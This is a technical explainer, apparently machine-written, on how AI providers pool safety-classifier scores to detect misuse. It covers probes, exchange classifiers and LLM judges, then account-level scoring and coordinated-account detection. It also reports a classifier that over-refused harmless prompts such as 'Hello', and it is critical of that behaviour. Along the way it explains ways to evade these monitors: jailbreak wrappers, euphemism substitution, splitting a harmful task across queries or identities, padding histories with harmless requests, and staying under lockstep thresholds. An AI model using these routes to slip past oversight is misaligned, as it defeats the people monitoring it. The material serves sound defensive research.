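# Finding attack campaigns, injection sources and model drift in safety classifier scores

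## What safety classifiers record about AI use

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks whether a prompt, an output, an agent action or a model's internal activity breaks a rule, such as a ban on help with weapons or with breaking into computers. Providers, the companies that run AI models and their classifiers, check much of what passes through the models. They mostly use the result immediately, to allow or block a reply. Each check also produces a score, a number that is higher when the item looks more harmful. The provider can store the score with the time, the account and the tools the model used. These records are called telemetry, and they can exist with or without the text of the conversation.

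Each score covers one item, but some of what a provider wants to know is spread across many. Someone misusing a model may split the work among several accounts, a web page with hidden instructions may reach hundreds of unrelated users, and a model may behave differently after an update. Pooling scores might reveal these patterns, but how well it works depends on what the scores measure, which varies considerably between classifiers.

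### One request and the row it leaves

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a test session (a session is one continuous conversation or agent run). A user tells an AI agent that they are resuming an "offboarding" job on a billing system and asks it to check which machines it can reach. In the next message, the user asks the agent to log in remotely and overwrite the payment ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the original. The user calls this sanitization, but it could be either routine clean-up or sabotage.

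Suppose the provider checks this session the way Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, a very cheap classifier (a "probe") scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If that score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two results:

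z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a raw score that is positive when the classifier leans toward "harmful" and negative when it leans toward "harmless". A standard function, the sigmoid, squeezes a logit into the range from 0 to 1. If the request to wipe the ledger gets 1.2 from the probe and −0.4 from the larger classifier, the final logit is 0.48, which comes to 0.62 after squeezing. With a blocking threshold of 0.80 there is no flag, a flag being the event of a score passing a set threshold. The agent runs the command and the log gains a row, something like this one (the values are invented, and the fields will vary between providers):

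| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:31 |
| Account / session / turn | A-5512 / S-90871 / 2 |
| Model version / classifier version | m-7 / c-31 |
| Probe logit (escalation threshold) | 1.2 (0.0) |
| Larger classifier's logit | −0.4 |
| Final score (blocking threshold) | 0.62 (0.80) |
| Flag / action | no / allowed |
| Tool used | remote shell |
| Offline review, next day | 84 out of 100 |

On its own, the row is a near miss. It is more interesting if the same account has forty similar rows, or if forty accounts each have one in the same hour.

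Rows can also have missing scores. *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live traffic, separates inline probes, which can stop a reply, from asynchronous ones, which only observe and send their results to logs and metrics. An inline probe can have a time limit and a rule for what happens when it fails, while the asynchronous probes work through queues of limited size (*Undercurrent*, 2026). A busy server may therefore let an item pass without a score. Larger classifiers can fail to return scores too. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, one language model returned no score for 394 of 116,589 items. The larger classifier's column has a more systematic gap because only escalated exchanges reach it, so its average describes suspicious traffic, not traffic in general.

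### Probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results to get a logit, and converts the logit into a score with the sigmoid function. This produces a score for every token, but single tokens can spike for no good reason, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in deployment.

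A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate language model. An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

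Google uses probes to detect when users ask Gemini, its family of models, for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read only the user's input and whose main difficulty was with long prompts. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a harmful sentence buried in a large codebase, and it missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The design the researchers selected averages the score within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, and it missed 3%. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions written to resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks built up over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so its overall accuracy depends on the mix of traffic.

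Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, described by Alfano and colleagues, adds memory by carrying a small running state from token to token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current word. It was trained on agent sessions cut into chunks (a request, an action, an explanation), each with its own label. The comparison below is with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that reads the same chunks as text. Recall is the share of harmful items caught. For the 5% and 1% settings, the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most that share of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

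| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful chunks, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Recall on harmful sessions, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Recall on harmful chunks, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Recall on harmful sessions, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

The first line gives the main result, which mostly reflects the probe's advantage in locating the harmful chunks within a session. At the looser setting, the probe and the judge are nearly level at detecting whether a session contained anything harmful, because a judge that misses one bad chunk usually catches another. In the ledger example, the probe flagged both the request and the agent's compliance, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. The probe has a larger lead on whole sessions at the strict setting,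 which is closer to what a provider with millions of users could tolerate.

These figures may be unreliable because a language model wrote the labels. When the researchers checked chunks that were labelled harmless but that the probe had flagged inside harmful sessions, many appeared harmful. The figures also combine easy and hard sources. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92% of harmful synthetic sessions but 73% of those from real deployment. Running the probe reduced output by 0.6% with 64 users at once when it had an extra graphics processor to itself, and by 4.8% when it had to share.

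### Classifiers that read the exchange

A separate classifier works on text and needs no access to the model's internals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got around it in two ways. They scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and had the model put it together, or they told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt. The second-generation system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the prompt as the reply is generated.

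The exchange classifier alone used 50% more compute than the old pair. Adding a probe to screen exchanges first solved this problem. Cunningham and colleagues ran the combined system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

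Anthropic's published accuracy figures measure something different from Reflection AI's. Anthropic paid testers to try to break the system and counted the serious jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the older design. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't measure recall on real traffic. Nobody can measure that directly, because the harmful exchanges that the system misses aren't labeled. The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that the system refused, and it approximates the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) only because nearly all traffic is harmless.

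### Language models as judges

A provider can also give the text to a general language model with written instructions and ask for a verdict. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) uses two methods to get a score from the model. In the faster method, the model must answer 1 or 0, and the score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of both answers. In the slower method, the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually settles the verdict, so the probability of the final token no longer reflects the model's confidence, and the researchers ask the model to state a score from 0 to 100 instead.

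Reasoning and training both improve harm detection. Martin and Roger measure this with AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After training only on one-token answers about cyber harm, the small open model Qwen3-8B went from 0.84 to 0.94 when allowed to reason. But a judge trained to spot cyberattacks also began flagging chemical harms and misinformation, and when the researchers asked a trained judge whether the user was French, it still answered yes for harmful conversations. Scores logged as "cyber" can evidently reflect other kinds of harm too, although general instruction training afterwards largely fixed the problem.

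Kramár and colleagues note that a judge as capable as the model it watches could double the total cost, and estimate that their probes perform comparably at less than a ten-thousandth of the judge's cost. Their solution resembles Anthropic's, with two thresholds: the system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends only the prompts in between to the judge. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. Their judge returns only yes or no, so the log holds less to compare later.

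Judges do well at not flagging ordinary work. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues found that the judge Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% and the Iris probe flagged 0.56%, both at the 5% setting. However, the judge processed each session as a whole, while the probe had to process it token by token.

### Slower review after the fact

Everything described so far happens while a user waits. Offline review happens later, so it can use a larger model, read a whole session and take several passes. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that offline classifiers can outperform live ones because they are free of these time and computing limits, and that Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks already in use. The report publishes block rates only for the live classifiers, including 99.7% on a set of biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks, so readers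 can't check how much better the offline classifiers are.

Slow review could resemble the workflow that produced Reflection AI's training labels. A language model reads the full conversation and divides it into chunks. For each chunk, a judge works through a fixed graph of policy questions over many calls, following both branches where it is unsure. The chunk gets a label only if all the branches reach the same result. This is too slow to run while a user waits, but a provider could run it overnight on the rows that looked odd, for as long as its rules allow it to keep the text.

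### Where the threshold comes from

A flag depends on both the classifier's score and the provider's decision about which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by giving errors on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and errors on harmless security questions a weight of 2. With different weights, the same scores would produce different flags.

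Anthropic moved in the other direction with Claude Fable 5, released in 2026. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of mostly acceptable requests around forbidden cyber uses, and that it made this margin wider for this model than for earlier ones. A security team that switched to the model without changing its habits would have collected more flags. Flag counts from before and after such a change are not comparable, so the illustrative row above stores the raw score and the threshold in force along with the yes-or-no result.

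### What a score does not mean

The ledger request's score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 62% of all items scoring around 0.62 are harmful. Classifiers can rank items well without being calibrated. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a score with an AUC of 0.985 on familiar data and found its values far too extreme. Its calibration slope was 0.545, while a true probability would have a slope of 1. On jailbreak prompts from another source, the AUC fell to 0.85 and the average gap between scores and actual outcomes grew from 0.045 to 0.366. A threshold carried over from the familiar data also did badly there. Rescaling the scores fixed calibration on the original data and several of the new sets but made it worse on another. A ranking of suspicious items can therefore stay useful after a change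 in traffic that makes the thresholds unreliable. How often a flag is right also depends on how rare misuse is.

The other misreading concerns what the scores rank. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) starts from the finding that probes for malicious input can exceed 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words and typical phrasing, then fail on unfamiliar attacks. Luo and colleagues tested whether a harmfulness score also predicts that the attack will work. They had the open model Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written once plainly and once inside a jailbreak wrapper.

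Scores based on attention (how strongly a model draws on each part of its input) usually come from positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper changes both the text and where attention is measured. Their technique, Active Attention Probing, inserts a short learned marker at a fixed position before the user's words and measures the attention it receives, which makes the plain and wrapped versions comparable.

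Wrapping harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27% and lowered their scores. Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed (the AUC for success was 0.22, where 0.5 is chance). A filter set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

There were only twenty-seven successes, and the automated judges that decided what counted as success agreed only weakly with one another. On a second model, Mistral, the ranking was close to chance. Still, the reversal appeared with several kinds of internal score and many attack methods, and the score did not clearly rank successful attacks higher for any combination of model and attack. The internal signals did contain information about success, since a classifier trained on them with success as its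 label reached 0.93.

These scores were taken before the model began its reply, so the finding does not carry over directly to classifiers that score replies. It does mean that a log of prompt scores records how requests looked. A provider that wants to know whether harm followed also needs a score for what the model did. The Iris probe has separate thresholds for harmful requests and harmful assistance. Assistance is harder to detect. At the strict setting, the probe caught 71% of harmful requests and 62% of harmful assistance.

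A provider that stores rows like these can try to identify attackers by looking for accounts with similar scores, timing and tool use. When a model has followed a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or file, and meant to redirect it), the provider can try to trace the injected text by looking for a page, file or sender that the affected sessions share. When scores shift across the whole service, the provider can investigate whether the cause is a change in the model, its users or the classifier that produces the scores.

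## From noisy scores to evidence about one account

Some pooling of scores is unavoidable, because misuse is so rare that most flags are wrong even when the classifier is good. The account is the natural place to start, because the provider already knows which sessions belong to it.

### Why one flag means little

Suppose misuse occurs in 1 session in 100,000, and a classifier flags 90% of those sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million sessions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%.

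Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easier to add more evidence later:

odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if harmful ÷ chance of a flag if harmless)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. The flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of misuse by 900, but the odds started at 1 to 99,999, so they only reach about 1 to 111.

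When the target is common, much weaker evidence is enough to reach the same probability. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), 26% of 305 social media accounts were bots, and participants could report accounts they suspected. Among accounts with exactly one report, 47% were bots. One report multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by only about 2.5, but that was enough to make the odds nearly even.

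Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) reports 81.5% precision for a filter that scores whole conversations, on a test set where 5.5% of conversations were attacks. If attacks made up 1 conversation in 100,000 and the filter kept its 90.8% recall and 1.2% false positive rate, about 1 in 1,300 flagged conversations would be an attack.

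### Several flags, and errors that repeat

Now suppose the provider has a million accounts with 50 sessions each. One account in 10,000 is abusive and misuses 5 of its 50 sessions, so the overall misuse rate is still 1 session in 100,000. The provider reviews any account with at least three flags.

Of the 100 abusive accounts, 99 reach three flags. If a harmless account's flags are independent, it has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of reaching three, so about 19 harmless accounts do too. Precision rises to 99 out of 118, or about 84%.

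That figure is an average over accounts with quite different records. An account with four or more flags is almost certainly abusive. Among accounts with exactly three, about 7 are abusive and 19 are harmless, so a reviewer who opens one will probably find nothing wrong.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that false flags are independent. Suppose 1 harmless account in 1,000 belongs to someone like a security researcher, whose sessions the classifier flags 5% of the time. About 46% of these accounts get at least three flags in 50 sessions, which adds roughly 460 harmless accounts to the review queue and lowers precision to about 17%. The average false positive rate rises only from 0.100% to 0.105%, so a provider watching that average would probably miss the problem. Requiring five flags raises precision to only about 37%, and the provider then misses 40% of the abusive accounts.

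Classifier errors repeat within an account because whatever caused a false flag in one session (the user's job, writing style or software) is usually still present in the next. A second flag therefore adds much less evidence than the first.

Error rates vary this much between kinds of use. Google's Gemini probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. A scam detector described in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations and 6.6% of harmless ones that resembled scams, although the second figure is only 5 of 76 conversations. Writing style can matter as much as subject. In tests from early 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that most of the specialized filters it covered flagged anything written in a jailbreak template,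 including a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

The clearest real case comes from Claude Fable 5. A June 2026 news article, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. He complained that the input classifier fired on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account", even for inputs like "Hello". An account like this would exceed any count threshold within days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges a similar pattern in a newer classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which programmers do every day.

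A provider can compare an account with others doing similar work, or count flags that appear to share a cause as one. It can also give less weight to a classifier that often errs on that kind of work. In the bot study, weighting reports by each reporter's past accuracy worked better than counting them equally, which offers some support for weighting classifiers this way.

There is little public evidence on how often providers get the final decision wrong. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans on appeal, about 3% of the number of appeals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since many banned users never appeal and a reviewer may repeat the original mistake.

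### Rules for combining scores

Counting flags is only one way to turn an account's history into a number. The table below applies four rules to three invented accounts. Every session not mentioned scores 0.02, and the flag threshold is 0.80.

| Account | Highest score | Flags | Sum of top five | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 sessions, one at 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.03 | −0.1 |
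| B: 50 sessions, six at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 3.50 | −4.7 |
| C: 500 sessions, six at 0.85 | 0.85 | 6 | 4.25 | −19.5 |

Which account ranks worst depends on the rule. Account A ranks worst by the maximum, because a single blatant session can raise the maximum and persistence doesn't affect it. The maximum also rises with the amount of activity. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages will flag at least one message in about 10% of harmless 100-message sessions.

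Counting flags ranks C first and gives B a zero, because B's six suspicious scores all fall just below the threshold. Summing the top k scores (here k is five) does take B's scores into account. An attacker also can't lower the sum by padding the record with harmless sessions, because low scores are left out. But heavy users have more chances to produce high scores by accident, so C still ranks above B.

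The running log-likelihood ratio applies Bayes' rule session by session, using logarithms so that each session's evidence can be added to a total. In the earlier example, an abusive account gets a flag in 9.09% of its sessions and an ordinary harmless one in 0.1%. Each flag therefore adds ln(0.0909 ÷ 0.001), or about 4.5, and each session without a flag subtracts 0.09. Since only 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, the total has to pass 9.2 before abuse is more likely than not. *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (2015) defines the standard sequential test, which ends with a decision of "attack" if the total goes above an upper limit or "no attack" if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise continues with more data.

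Unlike the other rules, this one uses the clean sessions as evidence. But it only compares the two descriptions it is given. Account C is flagged in 1.2% of its sessions, twelve times the harmless rate but far below the abusive one. The test puts C firmly among the harmless accounts, although C could equally be a researcher or an attacker who hid six bad sessions among 494 good ones. The result also depends heavily on the harmless description. If it describes a security researcher flagged 5% of the time, each flag adds only 0.6 instead of 4.5.

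A variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum) stops an attacker from building up credit through good behavior. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it on the turns of a conversation:

new total = max(0, old total + this turn's logit − average logit in harmless conversations)

The total can't go below zero, so a long clean history doesn't offset a later attack. With the numbers above, six flags in a row would raise account C's total to 27, however many clean sessions came before. Six flags spread evenly over 500 sessions would never raise the total past 4.5, because about 48 clean sessions cancel a flag.

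CUSUM, like any method that adds up scores, can detect an attack only if its individual turns score higher than ordinary conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested it on persona and role-play attacks, in which each message is polite and the harm lies in the story the messages build together. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, but CUSUM raised only 829 alarms. Even if every alarm came from a successful jailbreak, about two-thirds of the successful jailbreaks went undetected.

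*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) averages its evidence over the last ten prompts because one odd score can occur by chance. But Corll points out that an average never rises above its highest input. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average stays below a threshold of 0.7 however long the conversation runs. Corll instead starts with the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that matched any suspicious pattern, plus bonuses for several kinds of pattern, rising scores and repetition. Four matching messages at 0.5 give a score of 0.95, while a single match at 0.3 among four messages gives 0.41.

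The filter's 90.8% recall probably overstates its performance, because Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences already sorted into the kinds of pattern the filter searches for. Recall was zero on gradual attacks in innocuous language. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the persistence weight. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall by 12 points on the tuning data, because a fully persistent attack of the two weakest types scores 0.3 plus that weight, which is then just enough to reach the 0.7 threshold.

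### Repeated versions of a refused prompt

An attacker whose request fails will often reword it and try again. Each version may get an unremarkable score, but a provider can count the similar requests.

The idea predates chatbots. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping each account's query history to detect attacks. An attacker has to send a sequence of queries to find an input that fools a classifier, and the sequence can reveal the search even if no single query does.

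Corll measures similarity between consecutive user messages by breaking each one into overlapping three-word sequences and dividing the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. When at least three consecutive pairs score above 0.5, the conversation gets a bonus of 0.7, which alone is enough to block the conversation. Messages under 20 tokens don't count, since short replies often resemble each other.

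Automated attacks leave much more evidence. The method in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) used about 660,000 queries to develop one jailbreak and triggered many flags. Monitoring across batches of requests may be able to detect these flags.

Harmless users repeat themselves too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical and would look like an attack. With language models, someone polishing a prompt or running an automated test also sends many similar prompts. Counting only near-copies of a refused prompt should remove many of these cases, but not all. A user whose harmless request the model wrongly refused has good reason to rephrase it, and the classifier's one mistake then looks like several pieces of evidence.

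### When in a session the flags come

Most tests measure only whether a monitor flags a harmful session at some point, which means checking whether the highest score passes the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) also measures when the monitor flags the session. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result contains a prompt injection. The benchmark also includes harmless counterparts for both, and copies of harmful sessions in which the agent refuses partway through.

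Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one phishing example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14. At message 25 it agrees to send the email, which opens the window, and at message 68 it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker, which closes it. A flag at message 1 would be unjustified because the agent hasn't yet committed to anything harmful, and by message 71 a flag is too late to help because the attacker already has the passwords.

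The monitors are mostly language models that read the transcript as it grows and return suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The researchers tested 17 configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results for four of them, all using the open model Gemma 4:

| What the monitor judges | Split-up misuse: caught | First flag in window | Injection: caught | First flag in window |
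|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, intent of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation, agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious passages picked out by a first pass | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the whole conversation helps catch split-up misuse, but most first flags fall outside the window, nearly always before it. Many were triggered by preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Judging the agent's actions instead of the requests barely reduced performance on split-up misuse and made the monitor far better at detecting injections. The request-based monitor gave so many harmless injection transcripts its top score that even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of them.

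Pramod and colleagues used the test data to choose the thresholds for the timing results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma's share of well-timed flags on split-up misuse fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. The 10% allowance is generous too, because if 1 session in 100,000 were harmful, only about 1 flag in 10,000 would be correct.

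Timing matters less for judging an account than for stopping an agent. An early flag on a harmful session is still valid evidence against the account, even if it came at a bad time to interrupt the agent. On most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28–48% of the sessions in which the agent refused as soon as harm came up. These flags count as errors in the benchmark because the agent did nothing harmful, but a provider assessing the user would want to know about the attempt. When an injection causes the agent's harmful action, the monitor is right to flag it, but the user may be the victim, so a provider that adds the flag to the user's total may be counting it against the wrong person.

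### The path of a conversation

Another approach studies how the conversation moves and ignores how harmful each message looks. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, turns each message into a long list of numbers representing its wording or meaning, so that a conversation becomes a path through a space of many dimensions. It then measures properties of the path, such as its length, its net distance from start to finish, and how often it doubles back.

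The data are 7,525 automated attacks on four models using Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually over up to eight turns. Simple classifiers identified the successful attacks from their paths with an AUROC of 0.991.

The result was mostly an artifact of conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count from the data made no difference because path length carried the same information. When the researchers cut every conversation to its first six turns, which left 2,926 conversations, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Precision was about 30% in a set where 22% of attacks succeeded.

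The remaining signal does appear early. With only the first two turns, it was still above chance, while Llama Guard, a content classifier from Meta, was not. But every conversation in the study was an attack, so the classifiers learned to separate attacks that work from attacks that fail. The study can't show whether ordinary users follow similar paths.

Account records could easily have the same problem. A banned account stops producing sessions, so abusive accounts tend to have short histories. A classifier trained on past bans could look excellent by learning to treat short histories as suspicious, and then do badly on new customers. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without making the lengths equal, and the same check would make sense here.

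### Misuse split into innocent questions

The hardest case for any method that adds up scores is an attacker whose individual requests are all acceptable. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, sends them to the strong model, and combines the answers.

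To measure whether this helps, the researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that the weak model got wrong and safe models refused. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The attacker got 50.6% right by splitting up the questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure rose from 3% to 46%.

Llama Guard was poor at distinguishing parts of refused questions from parts of permitted biology questions, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

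Brown and colleagues then moved from prompts to users. Their simplest defense gave a classifier the user's most recent queries. It worked when about half the queries were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out of the window. The better defense is a form of the top-k rule. For each user, the system keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring prompts, however old they are, and a language model judges whether together they suggest misuse. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on a judge that can work out how the prompts are related.

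Attackers can still weaken this defense by mixing in more harmless questions, which forces the provider to accept more false positives to catch the same share of attackers. The defense also selects pieces using the original scores, which were weak, so an important piece that scores low may never enter the collection.

Later work has improved detection, mainly where the monitor has access to all the related requests. *TwinGate* (2026) matches requests with similar aims in traffic without user identities. At the same false positive rate, it caught more misuse split across requests than the defenses it was compared with. In the same tests, a monitor that checked a moving window of requests wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic.

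Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied an attacker who uses separate identities that the provider can't connect. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when given whole, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They tested ten defenses, including an adapted TwinGate, allowing each to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks. On kinds of task the defenses had not seen, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt.

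The researchers also proved that reading the requests more closely can't solve this. An attacker's request for a piece of code may be identical to an honest programmer's. The difference is in who combines the answers, which the provider can't see. If honest users keep stable accounts while the attacker keeps opening new ones, the provider can spot the attacker by the new accounts, at least until the attacker can retry and learn what gets through. But when honest users also arrive through new accounts, the provider can only increase protection by blocking more of them.

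An account's history is therefore useful only as far as the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts, while *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related conversations so that a monitor can review them together. Social media platforms have worked on linking accounts for much longer.

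## How online platforms detect coordinated accounts

Sellers of fake likes, followers and reviews need many accounts, and creating or stealing each one takes resources. They therefore use the same accounts for many customers, often against a deadline. Facebook and outside researchers built several detectors based on these constraints. Most need only a record of which account did what, and some also need the time of each action.

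### The same actions at the same times

Facebook used a system called CopyCatch to find fake likes on Pages, the public profiles of businesses and other organizations. Its input is a list of who liked which Page and when. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines the pattern the system searches for, called lockstep, as at least n accounts that liked the same m Pages, with the likes for each Page falling inside one time window. The windows for different Pages can be months apart, so a group can't avoid detection by waiting between Pages. An account can skip a few of the Pages and still count as a member of the group.

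No known method finds every such group efficiently, so CopyCatch searches outward from random starting points:

1. Pick one like at random and note its Page and time.
2. Collect accounts that liked the same Page at about that time.
3. Find the other Pages these accounts liked at about the same time as one another, and keep the m Pages that most of them share.
4. Drop accounts that no longer fit, add others that do, and re-center each Page's time window on the likes inside it.
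5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few rounds.

The system runs many of these searches in parallel. When Facebook investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013, it concluded that all 22 came from deceit of some kind. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows which likes on Facebook were fake. Beutel and colleagues repeated the whole search 20 times and found that, after the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the accounts caught in each run were new. The search probably finds most groups that fit the definition, but repeating it can't measure how many attacks fall outside that definition. On artificial data with planted attacks, a single run caught nearly all the accounts in large attacks but did poorly on attacks of the minimum size, 50 accounts and 25 Pages.

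The definition also limits what attackers can do with the accounts they have. Suppose the thresholds are 20 accounts, five Pages and one week (Facebook keeps the real values secret). An attacker with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on four Pages at once. On a fifth Page, the attacker can use only 19 of them within any week, because 20 would complete a lockstep group. The attacker can avoid this limit by retiring every account after four Pages, but then has to keep buying new ones.

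CopyCatch assumes that an account can take each action only once, since nobody can like a Page twice. Logins and photo uploads repeat, and its search would become far too slow if it had to handle them. SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, solves this by comparing accounts in pairs. Each record in its input has an account, a time and a shared object. The object can be a target, such as a Page, or a resource, such as an IP address (the network address a device connects from). Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The system then calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair:

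similarity = matched actions ÷ (first account's actions + second account's actions − matched actions)

It links pairs whose similarity passes a threshold. Any accounts that these links connect, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster.

Here is a small invented example, in which five accounts follow four shops on one day:

| Account | Shop P | Shop Q | Shop R | Shop S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
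| A | 09:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 | – |
| B | 09:40 | 11:30 | 14:20 | 16:00 |
| C | 10:20 | 11:50 | 14:50 | 16:30 |
| D | 09:30 | – | – | 20:00 |
| E | 18:00 | 19:00 | 21:00 | 22:00 |

With a matching window of 60 minutes and a threshold of 0.5, the pairs come out like this:

| Pair | Matched actions | Similarity | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 4 | 4 ÷ (4 + 4 − 4) = 1.00 | yes |
| A and B | 3 | 3 ÷ (3 + 4 − 3) = 0.75 | yes |
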